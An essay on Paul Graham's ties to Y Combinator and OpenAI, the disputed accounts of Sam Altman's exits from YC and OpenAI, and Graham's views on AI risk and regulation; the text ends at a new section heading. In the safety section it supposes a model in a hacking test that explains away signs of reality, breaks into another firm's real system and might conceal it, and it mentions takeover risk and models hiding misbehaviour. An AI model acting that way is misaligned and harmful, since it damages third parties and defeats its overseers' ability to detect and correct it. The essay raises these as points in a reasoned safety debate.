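# Paul Graham on AI: Y Combinator, OpenAI's Origins and the Altman Firing

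## Graham, Y Combinator and the founding of OpenAI

Paul Graham is a programmer, essayist and investor. He wrote two books on Lisp, a family of programming languages that AI researchers long favoured, and in 1995 he and Robert Morris started Viaweb, an early web-software company that Yahoo bought three years later. In 2005 Graham, Morris, Trevor Blackwell and Jessica Livingston, who is now Graham's wife, founded Y Combinator (YC), which invests in new companies and trains their founders. Graham's connection with AI comes mainly through YC. He chose Sam Altman to run it, and Altman co-founded OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, while in that job. Graham has since commented frequently on Altman, the dangers of AI and its effect on writing and work, often in short posts on X.

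Graham had also once planned a career in AI. In his autobiographical essay *What I Worked On*, Graham (2021) traces this ambition to a Heinlein novel featuring an intelligent computer and a television documentary about SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program that followed typed English instructions about a simulated world of blocks. Cornell had no AI classes in the mid-1980s, so he taught himself Lisp and reverse-engineered SHRDLU for his undergraduate thesis, convinced that the program was already some way towards intelligence. In his first year of graduate school at Harvard, he decided that AI, "as practiced at the time, was a hoax".

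Graham's early verdict applied only to programs that turn a sentence such as "the dog is sitting on the chair" into a formal representation and add it to a list of known facts. He concluded that these programs could handle only a small part of English that behaves like a formal language, and that teaching them more words would never let them handle the rest. He gave up AI but kept working with Lisp. His verdict does not apply to OpenAI's work, which built on deep learning, where a network learns from data and nobody writes the concepts in by hand. He also wrote the verdict down some thirty-five years later, when the failure of the older approach was common knowledge.

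### How YC works, and why Graham chose Altman

YC grew out of complaints about venture capital. Graham thought investors should make many small investments instead of a few giant ones, back younger and more technical founders, and leave those founders in charge. In March 2005 he and Livingston decided to start such a firm with his money. The four partners had no experience as investors and wanted practice, so they invited students to start companies over the summer instead of taking jobs. They received 225 applications, interviewed about 20 groups and funded eight.

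The improvisation became YC's method. Twice a year, YC funds a batch of startups and works with them intensively for three months, ending with Demo Day, when they present to investors. The founders in a batch have colleagues with the same problems, and often find their first customers among other YC companies. In that first summer, YC invested $6,000 per founder, so a typical startup with two founders received $12,000 for 6% of the company, which valued it at $200,000. At first the partners invested only their own money. YC later invested through funds that also include other people's money, which matters for who owns its share of OpenAI.

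Altman was a founder in the 2005 batch. By Graham's account, he began looking for a successor after a family illness in 2012 gave him time to think, and Livingston did not want the presidency. Altman at first declined because he wanted to start a company to build nuclear reactors, but he agreed in October 2013. Graham (2014) explained the change publicly a few months later in *Sam Altman for President*, writing that starting a company was becoming normal, that YC would have to grow in proportion, and that he was not the best person to make it grow. He called Altman "fearsomely effective and yet fundamentally benevolent", and said he went to Altman for a second opinion on hard problems. Graham had by then known Altman for nearly nine years, though any announcement of this kind would praise the appointee.

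Until the handover, a company controlled by the four founders owned YC. They agreed to let Altman reorganise YC, because a firm meant to outlast its founders could not remain under their control. Graham and Morris would retire, while Livingston and Blackwell would stay as ordinary partners. The 2021 essay dates Altman's presidency from the winter 2014 batch, but the announcement dates it from the following batch. Graham stopped working at YC in March 2014, apart from talking to startups for a few hours a week, and took up painting.

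### From YC Research to OpenAI

Whether YC founded OpenAI depends on what is meant by YC. Gruber (2026), who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, says that an offshoot of YC seeded the lab. Emails that came out in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman allow a more exact account, and they begin with Altman rather than with a decision by the firm.

On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI and that it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. In the message, which appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, he asked whether YC should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". He suggested that a nonprofit hold the technology for the world and that the researchers be paid as if they had joined a successful startup. Musk replied that the idea was "probably worth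 a conversation".

A month later Altman emailed Musk a plan, published by Internal Tech Emails as *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*. Seven to ten people would start work in a spare building in Mountain View. Five people, including Altman and Musk, would decide how to use the technology where the public good was not obvious. The researchers would get a competitive salary and equity in YC. The equity was meant to give them less reason to put profit ahead of caution than shares in the lab would, because its value depended on several hundred unrelated startups rather than on the lab's sales. Musk replied that he agreed with all of it.

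On 7 October 2015, in *YC Research*, Altman (2015) announced a nonprofit laboratory for work poorly suited to startups: research with a very long horizon, very open-ended questions, and technology that no single company should own. He promised $10 million of his own money. YC Research would begin with one group, which he expected to name in a month or two. He gave no hint of its subject, but the private correspondence leaves little doubt that it was AI.

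By 20 November the project had the working name "YC AI". Altman proposed a Delaware nonprofit with himself, Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever on the board. In an email that OpenAI (2024) later published in its own defence, Musk objected that the plan sounded like a subsidiary and said the lab should be "independent from (but supported by) YC". Altman had offered YC stock on top of a nonprofit salary to keep incentives clean, but Musk thought this "muddies the alignment of incentives".

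Recruitment was already running through YC. Greg Brockman, formerly chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, sent Musk the template for job offers on 22 November. Recruits received a letter from YC Research offering $175,000 a year, and a second letter offering 0.25% of each YC batch during which they were present, in return for advising YC. A YC employee would answer their questions about visas. Musk asked for wording less centred on YC, and for a default cash bonus that staff could exchange for YC stock or perhaps SpaceX stock. The terms still included YC equity in February 2016, when Brockman described the founding team's terms as $275,000 plus 0.25% of YC stock. New recruits could take their bonus in YC or SpaceX shares. According to one later account from inside YC, the first staff also worked from its offices.

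Little of this was visible when OpenAI (2015) introduced itself on 11 December. The announcement named Altman and Musk as co-chairs, Sutskever as research director and Brockman as chief technology officer. The donors were Altman, Musk, Brockman, Livingston, the investors Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel, Amazon Web Services, the Indian software company Infosys, and YC Research. Blackwell, the YC co-founder, was among the founding members of the research staff. The announcement does not mention Graham. Fortune (2015) accurately reported that Altman and Livingston came from YC, which may have made the firm look like more of a backer than it was. According to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, a running report on the trial, Brockman confirmed under oath in 2026 that OpenAI was initially supposed to be a research arm of YC.

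The announcement put the donors' commitments at $1 billion, a figure Musk had suggested. He had told Brockman in November that $100 million would sound hopeless beside the spending of Google and Facebook, and that he would cover whatever others did not. Federal tax filings show that the nonprofit received only $133.2 million in donations from its start through 2021, none of it from YC Research. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that Musk testified to giving roughly $38 million, including rent for the lab's offices, and Altman $3.75 million. In 2016 the tax authorities were still processing OpenAI's nonprofit status, so the Musk Foundation gave $10 million to YC.org, another nonprofit associated with Altman, which sent $10 million on to OpenAI.

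The amount Livingston gave is not public. OpenAI continued to list her on its website as an individual sponsor, and Brockman named her as a donor in an email asking Marissa Mayer, then head of Yahoo, for money. In the same email, Brockman said he was giving $100,000 himself, but he never did. Being listed as a donor is therefore stronger evidence of a promise than of a payment.

YC was thus more involved in OpenAI's founding than "Altman founded it while president of YC" suggests, but it is too strong to say that the firm founded OpenAI. Altman conceived the lab as a YC project and used the firm's name, equity and staff, which were available to him as president. YC Research was the first employer on paper. Livingston pledged money as an individual, and Blackwell went to work at OpenAI. Graham had stopped running YC some twenty months before the launch, and neither the announcement nor that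 year's emails show him taking part. He contributed earlier and indirectly, by building YC, picking Altman, and agreeing to a handover that left Altman free to take the firm into AI research.

YC's research nonprofit, YC Research, became OpenResearch in 2020 and is now independent of YC, although its *About us* page still lists Altman as a board member. By 2020, YC had acquired a different kind of interest in OpenAI.

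### YC's financial interest

A nonprofit has no shares, so YC could not get a stake in OpenAI through anything Altman, Livingston or YC Research did in 2015. A stake became possible in March 2019, when OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary to take investors' money. Altman became its chief executive and stepped down as YC's president the same year.

In May 2024 Graham wrote on X that he had just learned that YC funds had invested about $10 million in OpenAI. This was separate from the $10 million that Altman promised to YC Research and the $10 million of Musk's money that went through YC.org, which were gifts. Outsiders cannot easily check when Graham learned of the investment, but his account is consistent with his having given up control of the firm in 2014.

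The investment also gave Altman an indirect interest in OpenAI, because he has a stake in YC and YC has a stake in OpenAI. He has long said that he owns no equity in the company, and nobody has shown that he owns any directly. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, pointed out the indirect stake in December 2023 and argued that Altman should have disclosed it. On 12 May 2026, Altman confirmed the stake when he testified in the trial of Musk's lawsuit. The Mendocino Voice reported that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contrasted this with Altman's 2023 statement to a Senate committee that he had no equity in OpenAI. That statement was accurate about direct ownership but omitted his interest through YC.

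Molo also showed the court a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI, including the fusion developer Helion Energy. The holdings were worth over $2 billion in total, according to The Star's *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). The list covers only those companies, so it does not establish the value of his interest in OpenAI itself.

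For the size of YC's stake there is one figure. Gruber asked around and heard from a person who knows several OpenAI investors that YC owns about 0.6%. He does not name the source, and no filing or statement from either company backs the number. At the $852 billion valuation of OpenAI's funding round of March 2026, the arithmetic gives

0.006 × $852 billion ≈ $5.1 billion.

In November 2026 OpenAI raised $11 billion at a higher valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). At that valuation, the same 0.6% stake would be worth about $7.5 billion. The round could total $20 billion, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026), which would dilute the stake only slightly, from 0.6% to about 0.59%.

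Gruber's figure is roughly consistent with Graham's. If $10 million bought everything that YC now holds, and later rounds only diluted it, YC must have started with at least 0.6%, and OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary was then worth at most about $1.7 billion. That would place the purchase early in the subsidiary's life, which is plausible. This check assumes that YC neither bought nor sold shares afterwards and that OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 left YC's proportion intact. A better figure may have to wait, because OpenAI's June 2026 filing for a stock market listing was confidential, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Joins a Massive AI IPO Pipeline Now Worth $3.6 Trillion* (2026), and a US prospectus has to name only outside shareholders who own more than 5%.

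Gruber's evidence doesn't fully support his claim that Graham personally has billions of dollars at stake, which he thinks might colour Graham's public remarks about Altman. At the valuation Gruber used, YC's entire holding was worth about $5 billion. To have even $2 billion at stake, Graham would have to own about 40% of it, with the rest split between the outside investors in YC's funds and the other partners. He may well have a large sum at stake, but how much of YC's holding belongs to him or to Livingston is not public.

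## Altman's exit from Y Combinator and his firing from OpenAI

Journalists quote Graham on Altman's character largely because of how Altman left YC in 2019. The departure attracted little attention until November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and accused him of not being candid. Several people have since said that YC had also forced him out, and some of them gave similar reasons. Graham, who had picked Altman to run YC, has repeatedly denied it.

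### The 2023 firing

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. In its announcement, the board alleged that he "was not consistently candid" with the directors but gave no details, as Robison noted in *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO* (2023).

The directors had unusual power for the board of a company with outside investors, because the nonprofit they ran controlled the for-profit subsidiary. According to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, the charter even gave one director, Helen Toner, the power to halt OpenAI's efforts to build artificial general intelligence. But when the directors fired Altman, they could not keep him out. He set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" at his house in San Francisco and spent more than twelve hours a day on calls. Microsoft, the largest investor,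 offered to hire him and anyone who followed, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. By 22 November he was chief executive again, with a mostly new board.

People from YC took different sides. After two days, the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, who had been a founder in YC's first batch alongside Altman and later co-founded the streaming site Twitch. Brian Chesky, the head of Airbnb, which YC had funded in 2009, defended Altman publicly and advised him during the week. Of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat. He ran Quora, a question-and-answer site that had gone through YC in 2014.

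Later accounts include little of what Graham posted that week. Gruber quotes posts from 2024 and 2026 when he discusses Graham's public remarks about Altman, but none from the five days of the crisis. Graham's view of the 2023 firing is therefore much less well documented than his view of Altman's 2019 exit from Y Combinator.

The board's reasons came out slowly. In a podcast interview released on 28 May 2024, Toner said that the directors had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter. She said that Altman could always find an "innocuous-sounding explanation" when they raised a concern (Fortune, 2024), and that after years of this the four directors who fired him decided they could not believe what he told them.

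The fullest account is an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, published in the New Yorker in April 2026. They reported that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had collected about seventy pages of Slack messages to make the case against Altman and his ally Greg Brockman. The individual incidents were small. For instance, Altman had allegedly offered the same job to two people and been deceptive about safety requirements. On a call after the firing, directors pressed him to admit a pattern of deception. People on the call say he replied, "I can't change my personality." Altman says he does not recall saying this. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Marantz says there was "not one smoking gun", only an accumulation of incidents that persuaded people like Sutskever.

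That kind of case depends on whether the incidents form a pattern, so it matters a lot whether Altman's previous employer had the same complaint.

### Accounts of the 2019 departure

At the time, YC presented the change as something like a promotion. On 8 March 2019 it announced that Altman would give up the presidency and become chairman. Three days later OpenAI announced its for-profit subsidiary. In May YC published a blog post naming Geoff Ralston, one of its partners, as president. The post included a note that Altman was "transitioning to Chairman of YC". A few months later the note read that he had "stepped away from any formal position at YC", and after that it disappeared. The press reported that he had stepped down.

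The Washington Post challenged this version in November 2023, during the week of the OpenAI crisis. According to Al-Sibai's *It Is Happening Again*, three unnamed people told the paper that Graham had flown in from the United Kingdom to dismiss Altman in person. The Post's sources also described Altman as often absent from YC and absorbed in his other projects, especially OpenAI. That complaint is about attention rather than honesty, and it is more consistent with Graham's later explanation than the word "fired" suggests.

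Toner repeated the claim in her May 2024 interview, saying that YC had fired Altman and that people had hushed it up. She had no role at YC, so her remark is not first-hand evidence. On 30 May Graham posted a statement on X saying that the claim was untrue. He wrote that Altman had run YC and OpenAI at the same time for several years. When OpenAI announced that it would have a for-profit subsidiary with Altman as chief executive, Graham said, Livingston told Altman that YC should find someone else if he was going to work on OpenAI full-time, and Altman agreed. If Altman had offered to find another chief executive for OpenAI, Graham wrote, "we'd have been fine with that too". He said they "didn't want him to leave, just to choose one or the other".

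Farrow and Marantz give a different account, in a passage that Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026) reproduces. By 2018, they write, several YC partners were so frustrated with Altman's behaviour that they complained to Graham. He and Livingston "apparently had a frank conversation" with Altman. Graham then began telling people that Altman had agreed to leave but was resisting, while Altman told some partners that he would resign as president and become chairman. A 2021 filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission still listed him as YC's chairman. Altman says he did not know about the filing until much later.

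The article says Graham has been "unambiguous" in private that Altman was removed because the partners mistrusted him. It says he once told YC colleagues that, before the removal, "Sam had been lying to us all the time". Farrow and Marantz cite several unnamed YC founders and partners, and "contemporaneous materials" that the passage does not describe. They also print a statement in which Graham said, "We didn't have the legal power to fire anyone." He said the founders could only "apply moral pressure". Altman has maintained, including in depositions, that YC never fired him, and he told the magazine that he had not resisted leaving.

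Graham replied on X within days, linking to his 2024 statement and again denying that he and his colleagues had removed Altman because partners distrusted him. He also gave his account of how the remark about lying arose. He wrote that after Altman resigned, a partner told him that he and some other partners had been unhappy with how Altman ran YC. Graham replied that Altman had assured the founders that the partners were happy, so he must have been "either out of touch or lying to us".

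In another post, Graham explained the error by saying that every YC president tends to say the partners are happy, because saying otherwise would mean admitting to doing the job badly. Altman's successor, Ralston, said the same and was also mistaken. Ralston stayed until the end of 2022, when Garry Tan, a former partner and a founder YC had backed in 2008, took over. Graham says that YC's founders have now learned to ask the partners directly, and that the partners are happy.

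Altman remembers the job more warmly. In September 2026, he said YC had prepared him to handle competing demands and to accept that "we won't get every decision right" (Sataua, *Sam Altman learned at Y Combinator that powerful leaders can govern*, 2026).

### Fired, removed, pressed or told to choose

These accounts describe Altman's departure from YC in four ways: YC fired him, removed him because of mistrust, told him to choose between two jobs, or put him under moral pressure. The descriptions overlap, and some of the disagreement is only about wording.

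"Fired" is the easiest to test because, strictly, it requires someone with authority to dismiss. Graham says that the founders had no such authority. His 2021 autobiographical essay, published two years before anyone alleged a firing, supports him by describing how they gave up control of YC when Altman took over. Farrow and Marantz print his statement about legal power without disputing it and do not identify anyone else who dismissed Altman. The strict claim is therefore probably false. But people also say a man was "fired" when his mentor crosses an ocean to tell him that his time is up, and the Post's three sources may have meant no more than that. If so, they disagree with Graham mainly about what to call the conversation.

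By using the phrase "moral pressure", Graham concedes more than he did in his 2024 statement. There he described Livingston making a sensible point and Altman readily agreeing, which would have required no pressure. Read literally, Graham's later sentence says only that the founders could apply pressure, not that they did. Still, it would be an odd answer to give about a departure that involved none. Graham and Livingston had founded the firm and chosen its president, so they had a great deal of influence whatever the legal position. Their lack of a power to dismiss Altman therefore does not show that he was free to stay.

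The account in which Altman had to choose between YC and OpenAI fits the main public fact: he left the presidency of YC and became chief executive of OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary in the same month. One would also expect a firm to require that choice of a president who was taking on a second full-time job. The account has two weaknesses.

The first is Graham's wording. He reports that Livingston told Altman that if he was going to work full-time on OpenAI, YC should find a new president. Graham says the founders would have agreed if Altman had proposed keeping YC and giving up OpenAI, but he does not say that anyone suggested this to him. By then Altman was about to lead the new subsidiary, so nobody can have been in much doubt about which job he would pick. The founders could have been sincere about letting him choose and still have expected, or even hoped, that he would choose OpenAI.

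Graham's statement explains why Altman lost the presidency of YC but not why he lost the chairmanship. If the only problem was that Altman could not run two organisations at once, a part-time chairmanship would have solved it. YC announced one, but within months he had no formal position there. In The New Yorker's version, Altman had agreed to go, tried to keep a title, and lost it, which would explain the loss of the chairmanship. The changes to the blog post are good evidence that something was unsettled, since they do not depend on anyone's memory or on an unnamed source. They do not show the reason, though, and OpenAI's growing demands on Altman's time could also have ended the arrangement. The 2021 filing adds little, because its out-of-date biography may be the result of carelessness.

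Graham's account also has a smaller problem with dates. He says that Livingston spoke to Altman when OpenAI "announced" the subsidiary, but YC published its own news three days before OpenAI did. Graham presumably means that Altman told the founders about the plan in private. The conversation could then have happened weeks or months earlier, perhaps even in 2018, and may be the same "frank conversation" that Farrow and Marantz describe.

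Both sides can accept that some partners were unhappy with Altman, that Graham or Livingston, or both, raised his future with him, and that he agreed to give up the presidency. They can also accept that the founders had no legal power to force him out, and that OpenAI at least prompted the change.

Farrow and Marantz's account and Graham's cannot both be right about whether mistrust was the cause. The answer depends on when Graham heard about the partners' discontent. Farrow and Marantz report that the partners had complained to him by 2018, before the talk with Altman. Graham says a partner told him after Altman had resigned, and his comment that the founders have since learned to ask the partners directly suggests that he had not known before. If he did not know, the complaints cannot have been his reason for wanting Altman to go. If he did know, his explanation of the remark about lying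 is misleading at best, because he would not have needed a later conversation to work out that Altman's reports were wrong.

The two versions of the remark differ in content but not necessarily in timing. In the article, "prior to his removal" dates the alleged lying and leaves open when Graham spoke of it, so he may well have said something of the kind after Altman left, as he says he did. "Lying to us all the time" is a general charge, whereas "either out of touch or lying" offers two explanations for one false report. A listener could have turned the second into the first over seven years of retelling, or Graham could have remembered the first as milder than it was. He could also have said both, to different people.

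Partners might also have been honest but mistaken about why Altman left. Someone who complained to Graham in 2018 and saw Altman leave in 2019 could easily conclude that the complaint had worked, even if the founders acted because of OpenAI. That would reconcile the partners' memories with Graham's denial, but it would not explain why, according to the article, Graham privately gave mistrust as the reason.

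Graham's denial contradicts part of the New Yorker's account. Farrow and Marantz refer in their own voice to Altman's "removal", and Graham flatly rejects that description of what he and Livingston did. His denial does not contradict the article's most damaging sentence, which is about what Graham has said in private, because denying that the event happened is not the same as denying that he described it that way. The newsletter writer thezvi goes too far in arguing, in *OpenAI #16*, that the denial does not contradict the account at all.

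The founders probably pressed Altman to give up YC, and he probably gave up more than he first intended. Mistrust is a plausible but unproven reason for the pressure.

### Graham as a witness

Gruber has two objections to the way people use Graham's testimony. The first is that Graham's statements that YC did not remove Altman, or did not want him to leave, do not vouch for Altman's honesty. Gruber writes on Daring Fireball that a clear statement from Graham that Altman is a man of integrity would carry "tremendous weight", but Graham did not make one during a week of posting about an article on Altman's integrity.

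Graham's stated motive offers an innocent explanation for his silence about Altman's honesty. He wrote that he keeps insisting on his version not to defend Altman but because it is "so annoying to read false accounts of my own actions". A person with that aim would correct the story about himself and stop, as Graham did. His silence is still notable because he praised Altman's character unprompted in 2014. But he called Altman benevolent and effective then, which is not the same as calling him truthful, and it would be a mistake to treat his silence in 2026 as a coded accusation.

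The other objection comes from Gruber, who argues that journalists should disclose YC's stake in OpenAI whenever they quote Graham as a character reference for Altman. He accepts that the stake doesn't invalidate Graham's opinion. The recommendation is sound, because disclosure would take only a sentence and would help readers judge that opinion. In May 2024 Graham himself had written publicly about YC's investment, but few readers of a magazine article two years later would know that.

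Gruber's two points are hard to reconcile, however. If the stake were shaping what Graham says, he would probably endorse Altman warmly, and Gruber's complaint is that he hasn't. Graham has even volunteered publicly that Altman may have lied to him, which someone protecting an investment would be unlikely to do. Concern for his own reputation is at least as likely to bias him. Graham chose Altman and publicly described him as the right person to lead YC. If he removed Altman five years later for dishonesty, then he misjudged him, and his public statements since 2024 have been false.

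The witnesses on the other side are harder to assess than Graham, who speaks under his own name about events he took part in and can be held to what he says. Nobody outside the two publications knows who the Post's three sources and the New Yorker's founders and partners are, what they saw for themselves, or whether the two groups overlap. If they do, the reports corroborate each other less than they seem to. In the reporters' favour, Farrow and Marantz interviewed more than a hundred people for the article and, as Farrow told WNYC Studios, had spoken to Altman more than a dozen times by the end of fact-checking. They also say their account of YC rests partly on material from the time. A 2018 message in which a partner complained to Graham about Altman's honesty would show that Graham knew of such complaints before the departure, and would make his version of the later conversation very hard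 to believe.

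## Graham's views on AI risk and regulation

Graham's fullest known statement on the dangers of AI takes up a few minutes of a long interview that also covers startups and painting. The economist Tyler Cowen recorded it on 15 July 2023 for his podcast, Conversations with Tyler (2023), and released it on 9 August. ChatGPT was then less than a year old, and OpenAI's board fired Altman about three months later. Graham was speaking for himself, not for YC, which he had stopped running in 2014. YC and its president, Garry Tan, take their own positions on AI bills.

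Cowen asked why technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area, who had similar backgrounds and used to agree about many things, had split over AI. Some thought it would kill everyone and others thought it would be great. Cowen suggested temperament or genes. Graham answered that it probably depended on which side of the problem people chose to study, because anyone who looks for either benefits or dangers will find plenty of real ones. He said he kept both thoughts in his head and expected effects both "unimaginably good and unimaginably bad". He joked that this sounded like a recipe for oscillation, then said the oscillation was worrying too.

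This explains why the two camps list different effects, but not why they weigh them differently. Two people can agree on every benefit and danger and still disagree about whether to go ahead if one gives the worst outcome a 1% chance and the other gives it 50%. Graham offered no number, so the interview doesn't place him in either camp. The hopeful half of his view was public that same week in *Paul Graham calls A.I. ‘the exact opposite of a solution...’* (Mollman, 2023), where he describes AI as "the solution to far more problems than its developers even knew existed". If, as he says, he learned of YC's stake in OpenAI only in May 2024, it cannot have influenced these views.

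A question on an online forum, *Is this true?*, also attributes to Graham the observation that people who understand AI well worry about it more than people who understand it poorly. The page is undated, and the wording may be the questioner's paraphrase. If Graham holds this view, it is somewhat at odds with what he told Cowen, because it means the split is partly about knowledge and not just about where people look.

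One reply on the forum used surveys to test the claim. AI researchers polled in 2022 gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 14% to an outcome as bad as human extinction, while 12% of Americans in an earlier survey expected the result to be extremely bad. The reply found no great difference between the groups, but the researchers' figures are probabilities and the public's figure is a share of respondents, so the comparison can't show whether the claim is true. Another reply warned that people who know AI researchers through a forum about AI risk will mostly know the worried ones.

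Matuschak's *Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk* collects better evidence for a weaker claim, that some of the people who understand AI best are clearly worried. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks, and Yoshua Bengio said that a year earlier he would probably not have signed a letter calling for a slowdown. These examples don't show whether such experts worry more than everyone else.

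### The secure operating system comparison

Graham's argument started from a post by Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. On 29 April 2023 Miles wrote that making safe artificial general intelligence is like writing a secure operating system. It is hard to do, and "it's easy to convince yourself you've done it". Anyone who thinks it was easy has therefore failed. Miles was warning against false confidence, but he did not rule out success.

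Graham called the comparison "absolutely true, and therefore frightening". Miles's post omits Graham's reason, which is in the Conversations with Tyler transcript. Graham says there that nobody makes an operating system secure by sitting at a table and writing down principles. People try that, someone hacks the system, they patch it, and someone hacks the patched version. He thought a fraud-proof tax code would develop the same way. He had heard that the US code was basically a series of responses to things Mellon (presumably the financier Andrew Mellon) did. Cowen agreed only about some parts of the code.

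Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. People make an operating system secure by patching it after successful attacks, not by working out the right principles in advance.
2. Making AI safe is the same kind of problem.
3. So nobody can design a safe AI beforehand, and its makers will have to find the holes by watching it fail.

Graham's conclusion that AI's need for patches is "frightening" depends on a premise he leaves unstated, that some AI failures might not allow a second attempt. Needing patches is not frightening by itself. People have relied on insecure operating systems for decades, and although the attacks have cost a great deal, the victims survived and could install the patch afterwards.

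Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher on making AI do what people intend, holds a strong form of that premise. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano sees a meaningful risk of AI taking over within six to twelve months, and a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can. If AI took power away from the people who would have to write the patch, they couldn't write it. A smaller loss of control would also make patching harder, because a company can change a model on its own servers but can't recall one that thousands of people have already downloaded.

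Most disagreement over Graham's argument is about this missing premise. Someone who thinks an AI takeover is impossible can accept all three steps and still expect nothing worse than a long series of expensive accidents.

### Proof and gradual release

Graham's account of operating systems is too simple. Engineers did work out some principles of security in advance, such as giving each program only the access it needs, and much of the patching fixes places where they failed to apply them. In a few cases they have gone further. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a computer-checked proof that the code of seL4, a small kernel, does what its specification requires. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls what every other program may do. Such proofs can rule out whole classes of attack before anyone tries them.

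The seL4 proof covered about 8,700 lines of code, while an ordinary operating system has tens of millions. It also assumed that the hardware worked as described, an assumption attackers can exploit. For AI, size is a smaller problem than stating exactly what to prove. Engineers can do this for a kernel, for example by specifying that no program may read another's memory without permission. Nobody has written a comparable statement of what it would mean for a general-purpose AI to do no harm, and its behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers that no programmer chose. Formal verification is therefore a good objection to what Graham says about operating systems, but it gives little reason to think AI can be made safe. If anything, AI looks like the harder problem. Verified software could still help around the model, for instance by controlling which machines it can reach and whether it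 can copy itself.

A more hopeful reply is that safety does come from patching, but patching can work extremely well. Developers could release AI gradually, let people find faults while they are still minor, and fix them before building anything more powerful. Commercial aviation improved in roughly this way. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) puts aviation's record at about one fatal accident in 16 million flights. But aviation took 50 years to cut deaths per passenger-kilometre by a factor of about 100, halving them roughly every seven and a half years. The essay expects AI to go from the equivalent of bicycles to spaceships in a decade. Aviation also had the advantage that crashes are hard to miss and easy to count.

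Gradual release also depends on early failures resembling later ones. Developers can learn from a weak model's misbehavior because it usually happens where people can see it, but they would learn much less from a model capable enough to hide what it was doing.

To illustrate what patching an AI might involve, suppose a company tests how well a model can break into computers. The testers tell the model that it is in a simulation, but a configuration mistake has connected it to the internet. The model discounts signs that another firm's system is real and breaks into it.

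Much of this would fit Graham's description. The company would learn about the weakness only because something went wrong, and could then start to fix it. If the damage were small, the failure would also be recoverable, as the case for gradual release requires. Engineers could correct the network setting in minutes, but the model's readiness to explain away inconvenient evidence would be harder to fix because no single line of code produces it. They would also have to notice the break-in first, which they could not do if the model concealed it.

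Even if Graham is right that nobody can design safety in advance, people can still decide how fast to go. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes three abilities that safe development of advanced AI depends on: building new capabilities safely, judging how risky a given step is, and holding back when necessary. The secure operating system comparison is a reason for pessimism about building safely, but it makes good judgement and restraint more valuable, because developers who learn only from failures need time between one system and the next.

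In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, argued that AI developers must "pace the frontier", and Altman agreed (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years.

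Graham supports neither of them in the interview, because slowing development never came up. His argument favours delay in one respect, since patches take time. But if people learn about safety only from successful attacks, then pausing work on new systems also delays finding out what is wrong with them. Lifland's plan makes most sense if researchers can learn a good deal beforehand, from theory and from experiments on existing models, which Graham doubts.

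### Predicting the rules

Cowen also asked what AI regulation would look like in two or three years (mid-2025 to mid-2026). Graham replied that he had no idea what it would or even should look like, and that he couldn't work out a set of rules even if he had a whole day. He evidently thinks legislators would also be trying to work out rules on paper. After explaining the comparison with operating systems, he predicted that whatever the regulations were, they would be wrong. They would overregulate in some ways and "have huge holes in others".

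There are now some rules to compare with this. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, a few months after the period Cowen asked about. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

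The case for holes is easier to make than the case for overregulation. Both laws mainly require disclosure, and Amodei has proposed legislation that goes much further. His proposals, as listed in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), include testing and auditing, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, and a speed limit to stop AI development from becoming a fully self-improving loop. When the head of a company covered by the rules asks for that much more, the existing law probably does have holes. Still, the lack of a speed limit is a hole only if there should be one. A critic of overregulation could object that a company must report the same incident to two states under different deadlines, but that is a modest burden for a firm with half a billion dollars in revenue.

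Graham's prediction looks half right, but it was too vague to be proved wrong. He didn't say which activities the rules would overregulate, what they would miss, or how anyone could tell. Nearly every law has critics who think it goes too far and others who think it leaves too much out, so only a perfect law would have proved him wrong. He could have made a riskier forecast, for example that the first rules would burden small startups and fail to cover the first serious accident. The revenue threshold in New York's law would already count against the part about startups.

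Graham's tax code example is more useful than his forecast because it suggests how to handle laws that are bound to be wrong. Legislators who expect to amend a law need to learn quickly when it falls short. The 15-day and 72-hour reporting deadlines give officials in California and New York a way to find out, though Graham did not propose such deadlines and legislators would still have to pass the amendments.

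## Graham on what AI does to writing and work

Graham's forecast about regulation was vague, but he has been more specific about how AI will affect people who write, program or start companies, all of which he has done himself.

### The argument of "Writes and Write-Nots"

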